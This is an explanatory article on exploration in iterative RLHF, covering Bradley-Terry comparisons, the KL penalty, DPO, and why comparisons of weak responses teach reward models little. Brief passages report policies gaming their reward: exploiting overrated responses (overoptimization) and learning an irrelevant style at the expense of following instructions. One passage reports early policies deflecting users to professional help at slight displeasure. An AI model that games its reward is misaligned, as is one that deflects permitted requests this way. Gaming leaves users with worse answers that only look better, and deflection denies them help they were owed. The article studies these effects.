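# Online exploration with pairwise feedback in iterative RLHF: why it matters to collect higher-reward responses

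## What is iterative RLHF, and why does it learn from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A rater reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes responses like the winner more likely. In iterative RLHF, developers repeat this process in rounds, with the updated model writing new responses for raters to compare. Each round's training data therefore depends on what the model writes, and if all its responses are mediocre, raters can only pick the better of two mediocre ones. Researchers who study exploration in RLHF ask whether developers can get better results by deliberately steering the model towards responses that raters would like more than any it has written so far.

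Developers first train a language model on a large part of the web to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it generates text by drawing one token after another. At this stage, the model continues text instead of answering questions. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives a pretrained Llama model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and a statement that 2009 was a common year. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of this by training the model to predict good responses to requests, called prompts, token by token. But somebody has to write the responses, and the model learns only to imitate them. RLHF usually starts from the fine-tuned model and trains it on whole responses, including bad ones that it should learn to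 avoid.

By 2026, preference-based training had become one of several stages of post-training, the work that follows pretraining. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes models trained with a combination of RLHF, SFT, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and distillation from specialised teacher models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without RLHF because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. Anthropic still uses human choices for its frontier models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers.

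### Why raters compare

Raters compare responses instead of marking them out of ten mostly because people are bad at giving such marks. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. One rater's seven may be another's five, but they don't need a shared scale to compare two responses. They don't need to write well either, because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

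The winner of a comparison only has to beat the other response, so it may not be good. Even if both answers to a question are wrong, the model can still learn from the less wrong one. Some developers also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner. Anthropic did this with an eight-point scale in its early work, but reduced the ratings to wins and losses before training on them. The dueling bandit, an older problem in decision theory, is defined by the same kind of feedback, because each trial reveals only which of two options won.

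To get from wins and losses to something a computer can maximise, one needs an assumption about where the wins come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that stands for how good the response is to the rater. Then the chance that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

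where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If the first is ahead by 2, it wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. A lead of 4 makes that 98%.

Only the gap matters. Give the two responses rewards of 5 and 3, or of 105 and 103, and the first still wins 88% of the time, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal whether the responses to a prompt are all splendid or all dreadful, only how far apart they are. This does no harm to the training, since, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged as well. (The policy is the language model regarded as a probability distribution: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it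 answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.)

Developers can't observe rewards directly, so they train a reward model to estimate them. They take a copy of the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss to minimise is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$, which is large when the network scores the loser well above the winner.

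The Bradley-Terry model is an idealisation. Its weakest assumption is that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Groups of people can violate this even when every member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce these majorities. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, and add that reward models in practice predict raters' choices only about 70% of the time. The second point is weaker than it looks, because under Bradley-Terry a response whose true reward is higher by 1 wins only 73% of the time, and even a perfect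 reward model could not predict those choices more accurately. Most of the work on exploration keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption because it reduces the problem to finding responses with a high reward.

### What the training maximises

It would be natural to train the policy for the highest possible reward and leave it there. But a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure will find the strange ones that it overrates. The measured reward then rises while true quality falls, which is known as overoptimization. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

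$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a fixed model, usually the one that SFT produced. The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The larger the weight $\beta$, the closer the policy stays to the reference.

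This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

To get the best policy $\pi^*$, we multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. We then divide by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

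The best policy depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an ordinary one and an excellent one whose reward is higher by 2, and the reference policy writes the excellent one once in 10,000 attempts. With $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the excellent response by $e^2$, about 7, so that response remains rare. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy writes the excellent response 69% of the time.

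Real prompts have too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, so the classic recipe approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this recipe in 2022. Its reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and its reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

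Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt and on nothing else. It is exactly the sort of constant that comparisons cannot detect, and when one puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the policy itself:

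$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and the average runs over all the labelled pairs. The quantity $h$, which is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the response in question, plays the part of the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the size of the push depends on how badly the policy currently orders the pair. At the outset, when the policy equals the reference policy, every pair has a weight of one half. Once the policy puts the winner ahead by an implied reward of 2, the weight falls to 0.12, and the training concentrates on pairs that it still gets wrong.

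Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO in experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is also much simpler to run, which is why so many of the experiments on exploration build on it. It still needs comparisons, and its loss function is the same wherever they come from.

### One round of the loop

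Iterative RLHF, also called online RLHF, is an answer to that question of where. One round goes as follows.

1. The developers draw a batch of prompts, among them, say, a request to explain to a child why the sky is blue.
2. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt. Since it draws its tokens at random, the two will normally differ.
3. A rater reads both and marks the better one.
4. The developers add the new comparisons to those from earlier rounds and update the policy, either with DPO or by refitting the reward model and running reinforcement learning against it.
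5. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

A round can be slow when the raters are people. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. Its successor, Llama 3, went through six rounds of post-training, each ending in DPO, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). Academic groups can seldom afford any of this. Dong and colleagues trained a model on public preference data to choose the winners in place of people, and many published results on iterative RLHF rely on a simulated rater of this kind.

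Offline RLHF collects its preference data once. The starting model generates all the pairs (or other people's models do, with public datasets), raters label them, and no further labels arrive while the policy trains. DPO in its original form works this way. This approach is cheap, and anyone can repeat it on the same data. But the data stay fixed while the policy changes. Dong and colleagues point to a 2022 Anthropic training run in which the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ exceeded $e^{25}$ on average, or about 70 billion. Part of this is due to length, since a 250-token response reaches that ratio if each token becomes about 10% more likely. Even so, the trained model was writing responses that the starting model would almost never have written, so raters who saw only the starting model's responses could not have judged them.

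For the purposes of exploration, RLHF is online only if it keeps collecting new comparisons of responses from the changing policy. The policy always writes fresh responses during reinforcement learning, even in an offline project, but there the reward model scores them and no rater sees them. In the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, the policy writes new responses throughout the RLHF stage, while a fixed, publicly available reward model supplies every score.

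### Passive and active exploration

Going online changes which model's responses the raters see, but leaves open how to choose those responses. In the simplest version of the loop, called passive exploration, both responses are ordinary samples from the current policy, so they vary only because sampling is random. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain kind of answer, the raters will very likely never see it, however good it is.

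Active exploration is any deliberate rule for choosing which responses the model writes, or which ones the raters compare, so that the labels are more informative. The developers might have the policy write eight responses and send the rater the two whose ranking is most uncertain. Or they might add an exploration bonus to the training objective, a term that favours responses whose reward is still uncertain. Authors do not always distinguish active exploration from passive sampling. Dong and colleagues credit online data with helping to "strategically explore" the space of prompts and responses, but the loop they describe allows both responses to be plain samples from the latest model. A gain over offline training may then come entirely from fresher data, so a fair test compares an active method with passive sampling that uses the same number of labels.

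## Why do early rounds produce mostly low-reward responses?

In the first round of iterative RLHF, the policy is still the reference policy, so raters compare responses from the supervised fine-tuned model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that a reward model trained on such outputs learns from responses that "inherently have low-valued rewards". These rewards are low relative to what the same network can earn after more training, when it can write much better responses. That improvement is delayed because the starting model rarely writes an excellent response, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model, and a good response that nobody has compared can become rarer as training goes on.

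### Excellent responses are rare at the start

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer to a prompt once in a thousand attempts. Two samples then include an excellent answer about 0.2% of the time. Sixteen samples include one about 1.6% of the time, but the developers still need a rule for picking it out to show to the rater.

As a result, a whole round contains very few excellent answers to learn from. If the developers collect one pair for each of 10,000 such prompts, about 20 pairs will contain an excellent answer, and the other 9,980 will compare two ordinary answers. The 20 excellent answers also belong to different prompts, so they help only if the network learns what they have in common.

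### The KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point

In the usual formulation, the penalty in every round measures the distance from the original reference policy, not from the previous round's model. Kang (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that this kind of training only reweights responses the base model can already write, without adding new ones.

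*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reweighting keeps the best policy's probability for any response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy's. With $\beta=1$ the factor is 2.7, so a response that starts at one in a thousand can reach at most 2.7 in a thousand, however many labels the developers collect. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, which is enough for a rare response to become the usual one.

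The penalty is therefore a serious obstacle only when β is large relative to the differences in reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and suspected it was unnecessary. When β is small, the policy mostly stays close to the reference because it has no labels that would justify moving away.

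### A good response without a label can become rarer

Developers have to put estimated rewards into the exact solution for the best policy, and a small β magnifies the errors in them. Write $\hat r$ for the estimated reward and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is best according to it. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\hat\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

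Suppose the excellent answer has a probability of 0.1% and a true reward 1 higher than that of all the others. With $\beta=0.1$, a correct reward estimate multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 96%. If the estimated rewards are all equal, its probability stays at 0.1%. If its estimated reward is 1 lower than the others, its odds shrink by the same factor, and its probability drops to about one in 22 million.

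A reward model can easily underestimate a good response because it scores responses that no rater has seen based on similar ones. If raters have rejected a few clumsy analogies, the model may give low scores to all analogies, including a brilliant one. Chance can also cause an underestimate, since a response whose reward is 1 higher than its competitor's still loses 27% of their comparisons.

An overestimate tends to get corrected because the policy writes the overrated response often, raters vote it down, and the next update lowers its score. An underestimate is harder to correct because the policy rarely writes the underrated response, so raters rarely see it. In the example, even if all 10,000 pairs in a round answered this one prompt, the excellent answer would appear about once in 1,100 rounds. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang,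 Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process: after sparse feedback, the policy quickly stops sampling types of response that look poor, and the mistake may survive for many rounds. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so the policy shifts less than in this arithmetic, but in the same direction.

### A worst case for plain sampling

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the rarity of good responses alone can stall online DPO, and they use this result to motivate an exploration bonus. Their example has a single prompt with two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½. The reference policy writes the good one with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. In each round, online DPO collects one labelled pair and refits the policy to all the labels so far, choosing between only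 the reference policy and the best policy.

Most of the time, both draws are the ordinary response, so the rater compares two identical texts. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. Such data don't favor any other policy over the reference policy, so the proof assumes the algorithm stays there. Both draws are the ordinary response with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, so the chance of this happening in $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds in a row is roughly $1/e$, or 37%.

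A policy that always wrote the good response would have an expected reward of 1 and a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)=1/8$, for a net value of 7/8. The reference policy has an expected reward of $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ and no penalty. Since ε is below one half, its value is less than 3/4, so staying at the reference policy loses at least 1/8 in each of those rounds.

The number of rounds grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. With one label per round, it is 6 for $\beta=0.05$, about 260 for $\beta=0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. This is negligible at $\beta=0.05$ but prohibitive at $\beta=0.01$. Xie and colleagues state the result for $\beta$ below about 0.087, slightly less than the 0.1 in their own experiments. However, the number of rounds depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the rewards. If the two rewards were 10 and 5, and the good response were as rare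 as it is for $\beta=0.01$, then $\beta=0.1$ would also give 134,000 rounds.

This is a worst case, and the construction leaves out much of what helps in practice. The good response becomes rarer as β shrinks because the proof uses a different reference policy for each β. The algorithm also breaks every tie by keeping the current policy. Most importantly, the two responses have nothing in common, whereas a real model trained to prefer the clearer of two ordinary explanations will also become more likely to write a very clear one. The proposition rules out a general guarantee that online DPO finds good responses quickly, but it doesn't show that online DPO usually fails to find them quickly.

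Fresh data do not solve the problem either. In the example, online DPO does no better than offline DPO would, even though every response comes from the current policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that relying only on the policy's randomness leads to too little exploration, even with many samples.

In apparent contrast, Wu and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no exploration bonus, which draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, has regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof depends on the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which limits how rare any response can become, so ordinary sampling keeps producing evidence about every response. However, the same factor multiplies their bound on the regret. The factor is about 22,000 at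 $\beta=0.1$ and a 44-digit number at $\beta=0.01$, so the theorem doesn't rule out a very long initial period of low-reward responses.

Kang proves a stronger guarantee under a weaker criterion, which judges the learner only by the response that its reward model ranks first. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, provided that the best response to each prompt leads all the others by a clear margin under every reward function the learner considers. This may explain why plain sampling often works well, but a limit on total regret does not guarantee that the first few rounds will be good.

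### How much depends on the base model

Some of this cost is avoidable and some is not. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the two by counting labels and sampled responses separately. Their measure of the starting model is the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

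the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. Roughly speaking, it is the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a high-reward one appears by chance. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the best policy lifts the excellent answer from 0.1% to 96%, so the coefficient is about 960.

With passive exploration, poor coverage increases the number of labels raters must provide. In the worst case, online DPO needs a number of labels at least proportional to the smaller of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. With active exploration, the number of labels can instead depend on how many features describe a response, and hardly at all on how rare good responses are.

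Computation also limits exploration. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that finds its responses by sampling from the model must either collect feedback on a number of responses equal to at least an eighth of all possible ones, or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling exponential in $1/\beta$. In their proof, the algorithm must find one good response to one prompt. It can sample from the base model until the response turns up, or it can search blindly for parameter settings that favour the response, which takes time exponential in the number of features.

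Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few labels and comes close to this minimum amount of sampling. It draws many responses from the base model but requests feedback only on pairs that differ in a way that earlier feedback has not covered. If the base model almost never writes a good answer, finding one still takes a lot of computing time, but raters no longer have to read all the failures.

These theorems apply to a simple class of models, in which a weighted sum of fixed features adjusts the reference policy's probabilities. One example is a network with every layer frozen except the last. The feedback is a numerical reward, although the algorithm extends to comparisons. Foster and colleagues present this simple case as a starting point, and it is an open question whether networks behave the same way when every layer is trained.

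### How rewards rise from round to round

In experiments with ordinary online training, rewards start low and climb steadily. As a baseline for their own method, Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of plain iterative DPO on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. A fixed reward model, rather than people, chose the preferred response in each pair and scored the results. They tested each model on instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark for chat models, and on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts.

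| Model | Average reward, AlpacaEval prompts | Average reward, prompts like those in training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −7.92 | −5.54 |
| After round 1 | −6.02 | −4.50 |
| After round 2 | −3.34 | −3.59 |
| After round 3 | −0.02 | −2.36 |

Since comparisons determine only differences in reward, the zero of this scale is arbitrary. The averages of −7.92 for the first responses and −0.02 for the final ones therefore don't show how good either set was in absolute terms. For the same reason, scores are comparable within a column but not across the two columns.

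Differences within a column are meaningful. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average reward rose by 1.90 in the first round, 2.68 in the second and 3.32 in the third, so it was still rising when the experiment ended. Each round's response pairs come from the model as it was at the start of that round. On prompts like those in training, the responses labelled in the first round therefore scored about 3.2 lower than the final model's, and those labelled in the third round still scored about 1.2 lower. Part of the rise may be overoptimization, since the same reward model supplied both the labels and the scores.

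Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already encountered the shortage of good responses in 2022, with human raters. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and then trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used to train the policies gave higher scores than the other. The researchers concluded that reward models become less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of data there.

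To remedy this, they repeated the whole loop about once a week, with crowdworkers comparing responses from the best policies so far. They gathered three batches of helpfulness data. The first came mostly from models without RLHF, the second from models that wrote several responses and kept those that an early reward model scored highest, and the third from the weekly RLHF models. According to a reward model trained on all the data, quality rose with each batch. That model's accuracy in predicting the crowdworkers' choices fell from 74% on the first batch to 70% on the second and 67% on the third, because good responses are harder to tell apart.

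The later data also produced a better model. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on an equal number drawn evenly from all three batches, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A third of its data came from the batch that a reward model had filtered, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the weekly retraining.

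Two of their observations show how good responses can stay missing from the data even when training is online. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which narrows the data for the next round, so they had crowdworkers use several versions of the model at once. For harmlessness, they had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses. The resulting data showed what to avoid but almost nothing about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. Some early policies learned an easy substitute, advising users to seek professional help whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure.

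## Why do comparisons with weak responses teach so little?

In early rounds, most pairs consist of two ordinary responses, and a few pair an ordinary response with an excellent one. Neither kind teaches a reward model much about the best responses. If both responses are ordinary, the rater's choice gives information about ordinary responses, and the model has to extrapolate to better ones. If one is excellent, it nearly always wins, so the developers could have predicted the label without paying for it.

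### Two weak responses

Suppose raters compare pairs of short, vague explanations of why the sky is blue, and usually prefer the longer one because it contains at least one relevant fact. A reward model trained on these labels may learn that longer is better. That is true of these responses, but in good explanations extra length is often padding. The data doesn't correct this mistake because no pair contains two good explanations.

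Bai and colleagues found an example of reward models failing on unfamiliar text. They wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, they said they didn't know, and in the other they explained the process fluently but got the number of electors wrong. Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. The researchers suspected this was because the models were trained only on text written by language models, which contained nothing like this polished but false answer.

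### One strong response and one weak one

How much one label reveals about a reward gap follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\Delta$ be the gap and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that the first response wins. Write $c=1$ if it does win and $c=0$ if it loses. The log-probability of the label is $c\log p+(1-c)\log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is simply $c-p$. This derivative measures how hard the label pulls on the estimate of the gap. At the true gap it averages zero, and its variance is

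$$I(\Delta)=p(1-p)=\sigma'(\Delta).$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information, $I$. It equals the slope of the sigmoid. Where the curve is flat, even a large change in the gap barely changes the chance of winning, so we can't detect that change from wins and losses. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information in one label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
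|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is. By the conversion that Bai and colleagues use, one unit of reward equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so a reward gap of 10 corresponds to the gap between a champion rated 2,800 and a player rated about 1,060.

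Comparisons teach even less when the rater is careless. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the maximum information in one label scales with the square of the rater's attention, so if a rater responds half as strongly to differences in quality, that maximum falls to a quarter.

The training signal also fades, as it does in DPO. Once a reward model scores the winner 5 points above the loser, the pair gets only 0.7% of the maximum weight. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) reports the same effect in combinatorial optimization, where programs search for things like the shortest route. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model's sigmoid with an exponential function, which never flattens out, gave better results on large or hard problems, but the sigmoid did better on small ones.

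### An example with three responses

Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and the developers want to know which of the two good ones is better. If they compare each with the weak one, the response with reward 8 wins 99.966% of the time and the response with reward 10 wins 99.995%. In 10,000 comparisons each, the first loses about 3.4 times on average and the second about 0.5 times.

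The developers learn about the order of the two good responses only from these few upsets. Even after 20,000 labels, there is about a one in ten chance that the better response has lost at least as often as the other. There is also a 64% chance that the better response has never lost, in which case the data put no upper limit on its reward, because a higher estimate always fits slightly better.

If a rater compares the two good responses directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. The majority of nine such labels is right 99.8% of the time, and a few dozen labels also give a fair estimate of the gap between the two responses.

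The first few comparisons with the weak response showed that both good responses were far better, but the thousands that followed mostly repeated that result.

### Where the exponential bounds come from

Theorists who ask how many labels online RLHF needs run into the same flat curve. Labels directly limit the error in a model's predicted win probabilities, but regret depends on the error in its rewards. Chen and colleagues trace the trouble to the step from one to the other. If $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ are the estimated win probability and reward of response $y$ against response $y'$, and $P$ and $r$ the true ones, then approximately

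$$|\hat r-r|\approx\frac{|\hat P-P|}{\sigma'\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)}.$$

For a large gap $\Delta$, the slope in the denominator is close to $e^{-\Delta}$. In the worst case, the gap equals the range of rewards, $R_{\max}$, and the error grows by a factor of about $e^{R_{\max}}$, or 22,000 for a range of 10. In the example above, a difference of 0.03 percentage points in the win rate against the weak response corresponds to a reward difference of 2, compared with about 0.001 for a win rate between two nearly equal responses.

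The number of labels required grows roughly as $e^{R_{\max}}$. It would grow with the square of this factor if all labels were equally noisy, but near-certain labels are much less noisy than others.

Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of existing algorithms, not just a result of loose proofs. If the second response always comes from a poor model, the current policy's response keeps winning even when it is far from the best, and the labels don't show how to improve it. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential by gradually improving the model that supplies the second response.

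Still, a worst-case bound may not describe ordinary training. The reward gap between two samples from the same policy is usually much smaller than $R_{\max}$. Bai and colleagues' reward model correctly predicted 67% to 74% of choices across their three batches of data. If its probabilities were about right, typical gaps were around 1, and a label at that gap still carries about 80% of the maximum information.

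Even a comparison with the starting model can have an uncertain outcome. After three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the trained model outscored the starting model on 91% of prompts, so always predicting a win for the trained model would have been wrong about 9% of the time.

Zhao and Jun (2026) similarly object, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, that most theoretical guarantees for choosing which pairs to label are worst-case and ignore how hard the particular problem is. They prove a bound that depends on the gaps between the available responses. It is close to the best possible, but only up to a constant that depends on the largest gap.

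### Why errors among the best responses matter most

A reward model that misjudges excellent responses does little harm while the policy rarely writes them. But training moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out the consequences in a simple case. They assume that the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model gives out the same set of scores but may attach them to the wrong responses. Let $t(u)$ be the true reward of a response with score $u$. The best policy according to the reward model then has an expected true reward of

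$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

The policy moves equally far from the reference policy whatever the mistakes, so only the quality of its responses changes. The exponential shows which mistakes count. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores receives 63% of the policy's probability, and the bottom half receives 0.7%. For particular mistakes, the formula gives these results:

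| Reward model's mistake | Expected true reward, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| Reverses the order of the bottom half | 0.898 |
| Reverses the order of the top half | 0.595 |
| Reverses the order of the top tenth | 0.890 |
| Puts the worst 1% of responses above all others | 0.815 |

The reward model's ranking mistakes do great harm in the top half of responses but hardly matter in the bottom half. However, misranking responses within the top tenth causes a loss of only 0.01, because all of those responses are good. Ranking a few terrible responses at the top causes a loss more than eight times as large. The dangerous errors are therefore among the responses that the reward model scores highly, whether or not those responses are good.

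Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) reach a compatible conclusion for policy gradient methods such as PPO. They analyse a simple policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. If a response's estimated reward is below the policy's current average, the response generally gains no probability, so the exact size of the error in that estimate is unimportant. An error in the estimated reward of a very improbable response also has almost no effect.

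These results are only partly reassuring for exploration. Shang and colleagues make an exception for underrating the best response, which does limit the policy's performance. An error on a response that is improbable in one round can also matter in a later round, once the policy has become more likely to produce it.

If a mediocre response starts out more likely than the best one, it can provably attract so much probability that progress stalls for an arbitrarily long time. In that case, underrating the mediocre response can speed up learning.

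### How accurate reward models are at the top

In most measurements, good responses are harder to rank. *Chasing the Tail* tests a reward model that grades each response against a checklist written by GPT-4.1. The reward model's choice between two responses matched GPT-4.1's own choice on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B. The second figure is below 50% because good responses often satisfy the same checklist items, and the resulting ties count as errors.

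Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 refine each checklist using the differences between two further responses. With two responses from a good model, accuracy on the stronger pairs rose to 42.2%, a gain small enough to be chance. With two from a better model, it rose to 45.8%, and with four such pairs, to 49.2%. On the weaker pairs, one pair of good responses helped slightly more than one pair of better ones. This is direct evidence that a reward model learns to rank excellent responses mainly from other excellent responses, although it comes from checklists rather than a Bradley-Terry model.

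A reward model's accuracy can fall for reasons other than a lack of data. Bai and colleagues also saw accuracy decline when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. Of the three possible reasons they gave, more data would fix only the shortage of good responses. The other two are that good responses take more skill to judge and that their scores are close together.

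Some reward model errors are too large for close scores to explain. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a popular reward model to score answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, although both answers are correct. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. The best reward models agree with 94% of the preferences in RewardBench, a standard benchmark, but such tests usually assume that one response is better than the rest.

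A policy can learn to exploit these meaningless differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a policy on a reward for following instructions mixed with a secondary reward for an irrelevant style. The policy learned the style but followed instructions less well.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, can also get worse as the policy improves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the policy's scores shift during training, so a conversion from scores to probabilities fitted earlier stops being valid.

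This is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose probabilities stayed fairly accurate on 25,600 answers from a changing policy. Its average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge, and the average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But the policy was a small model, and an answer key determined correctness, which is a simpler target than human preference.

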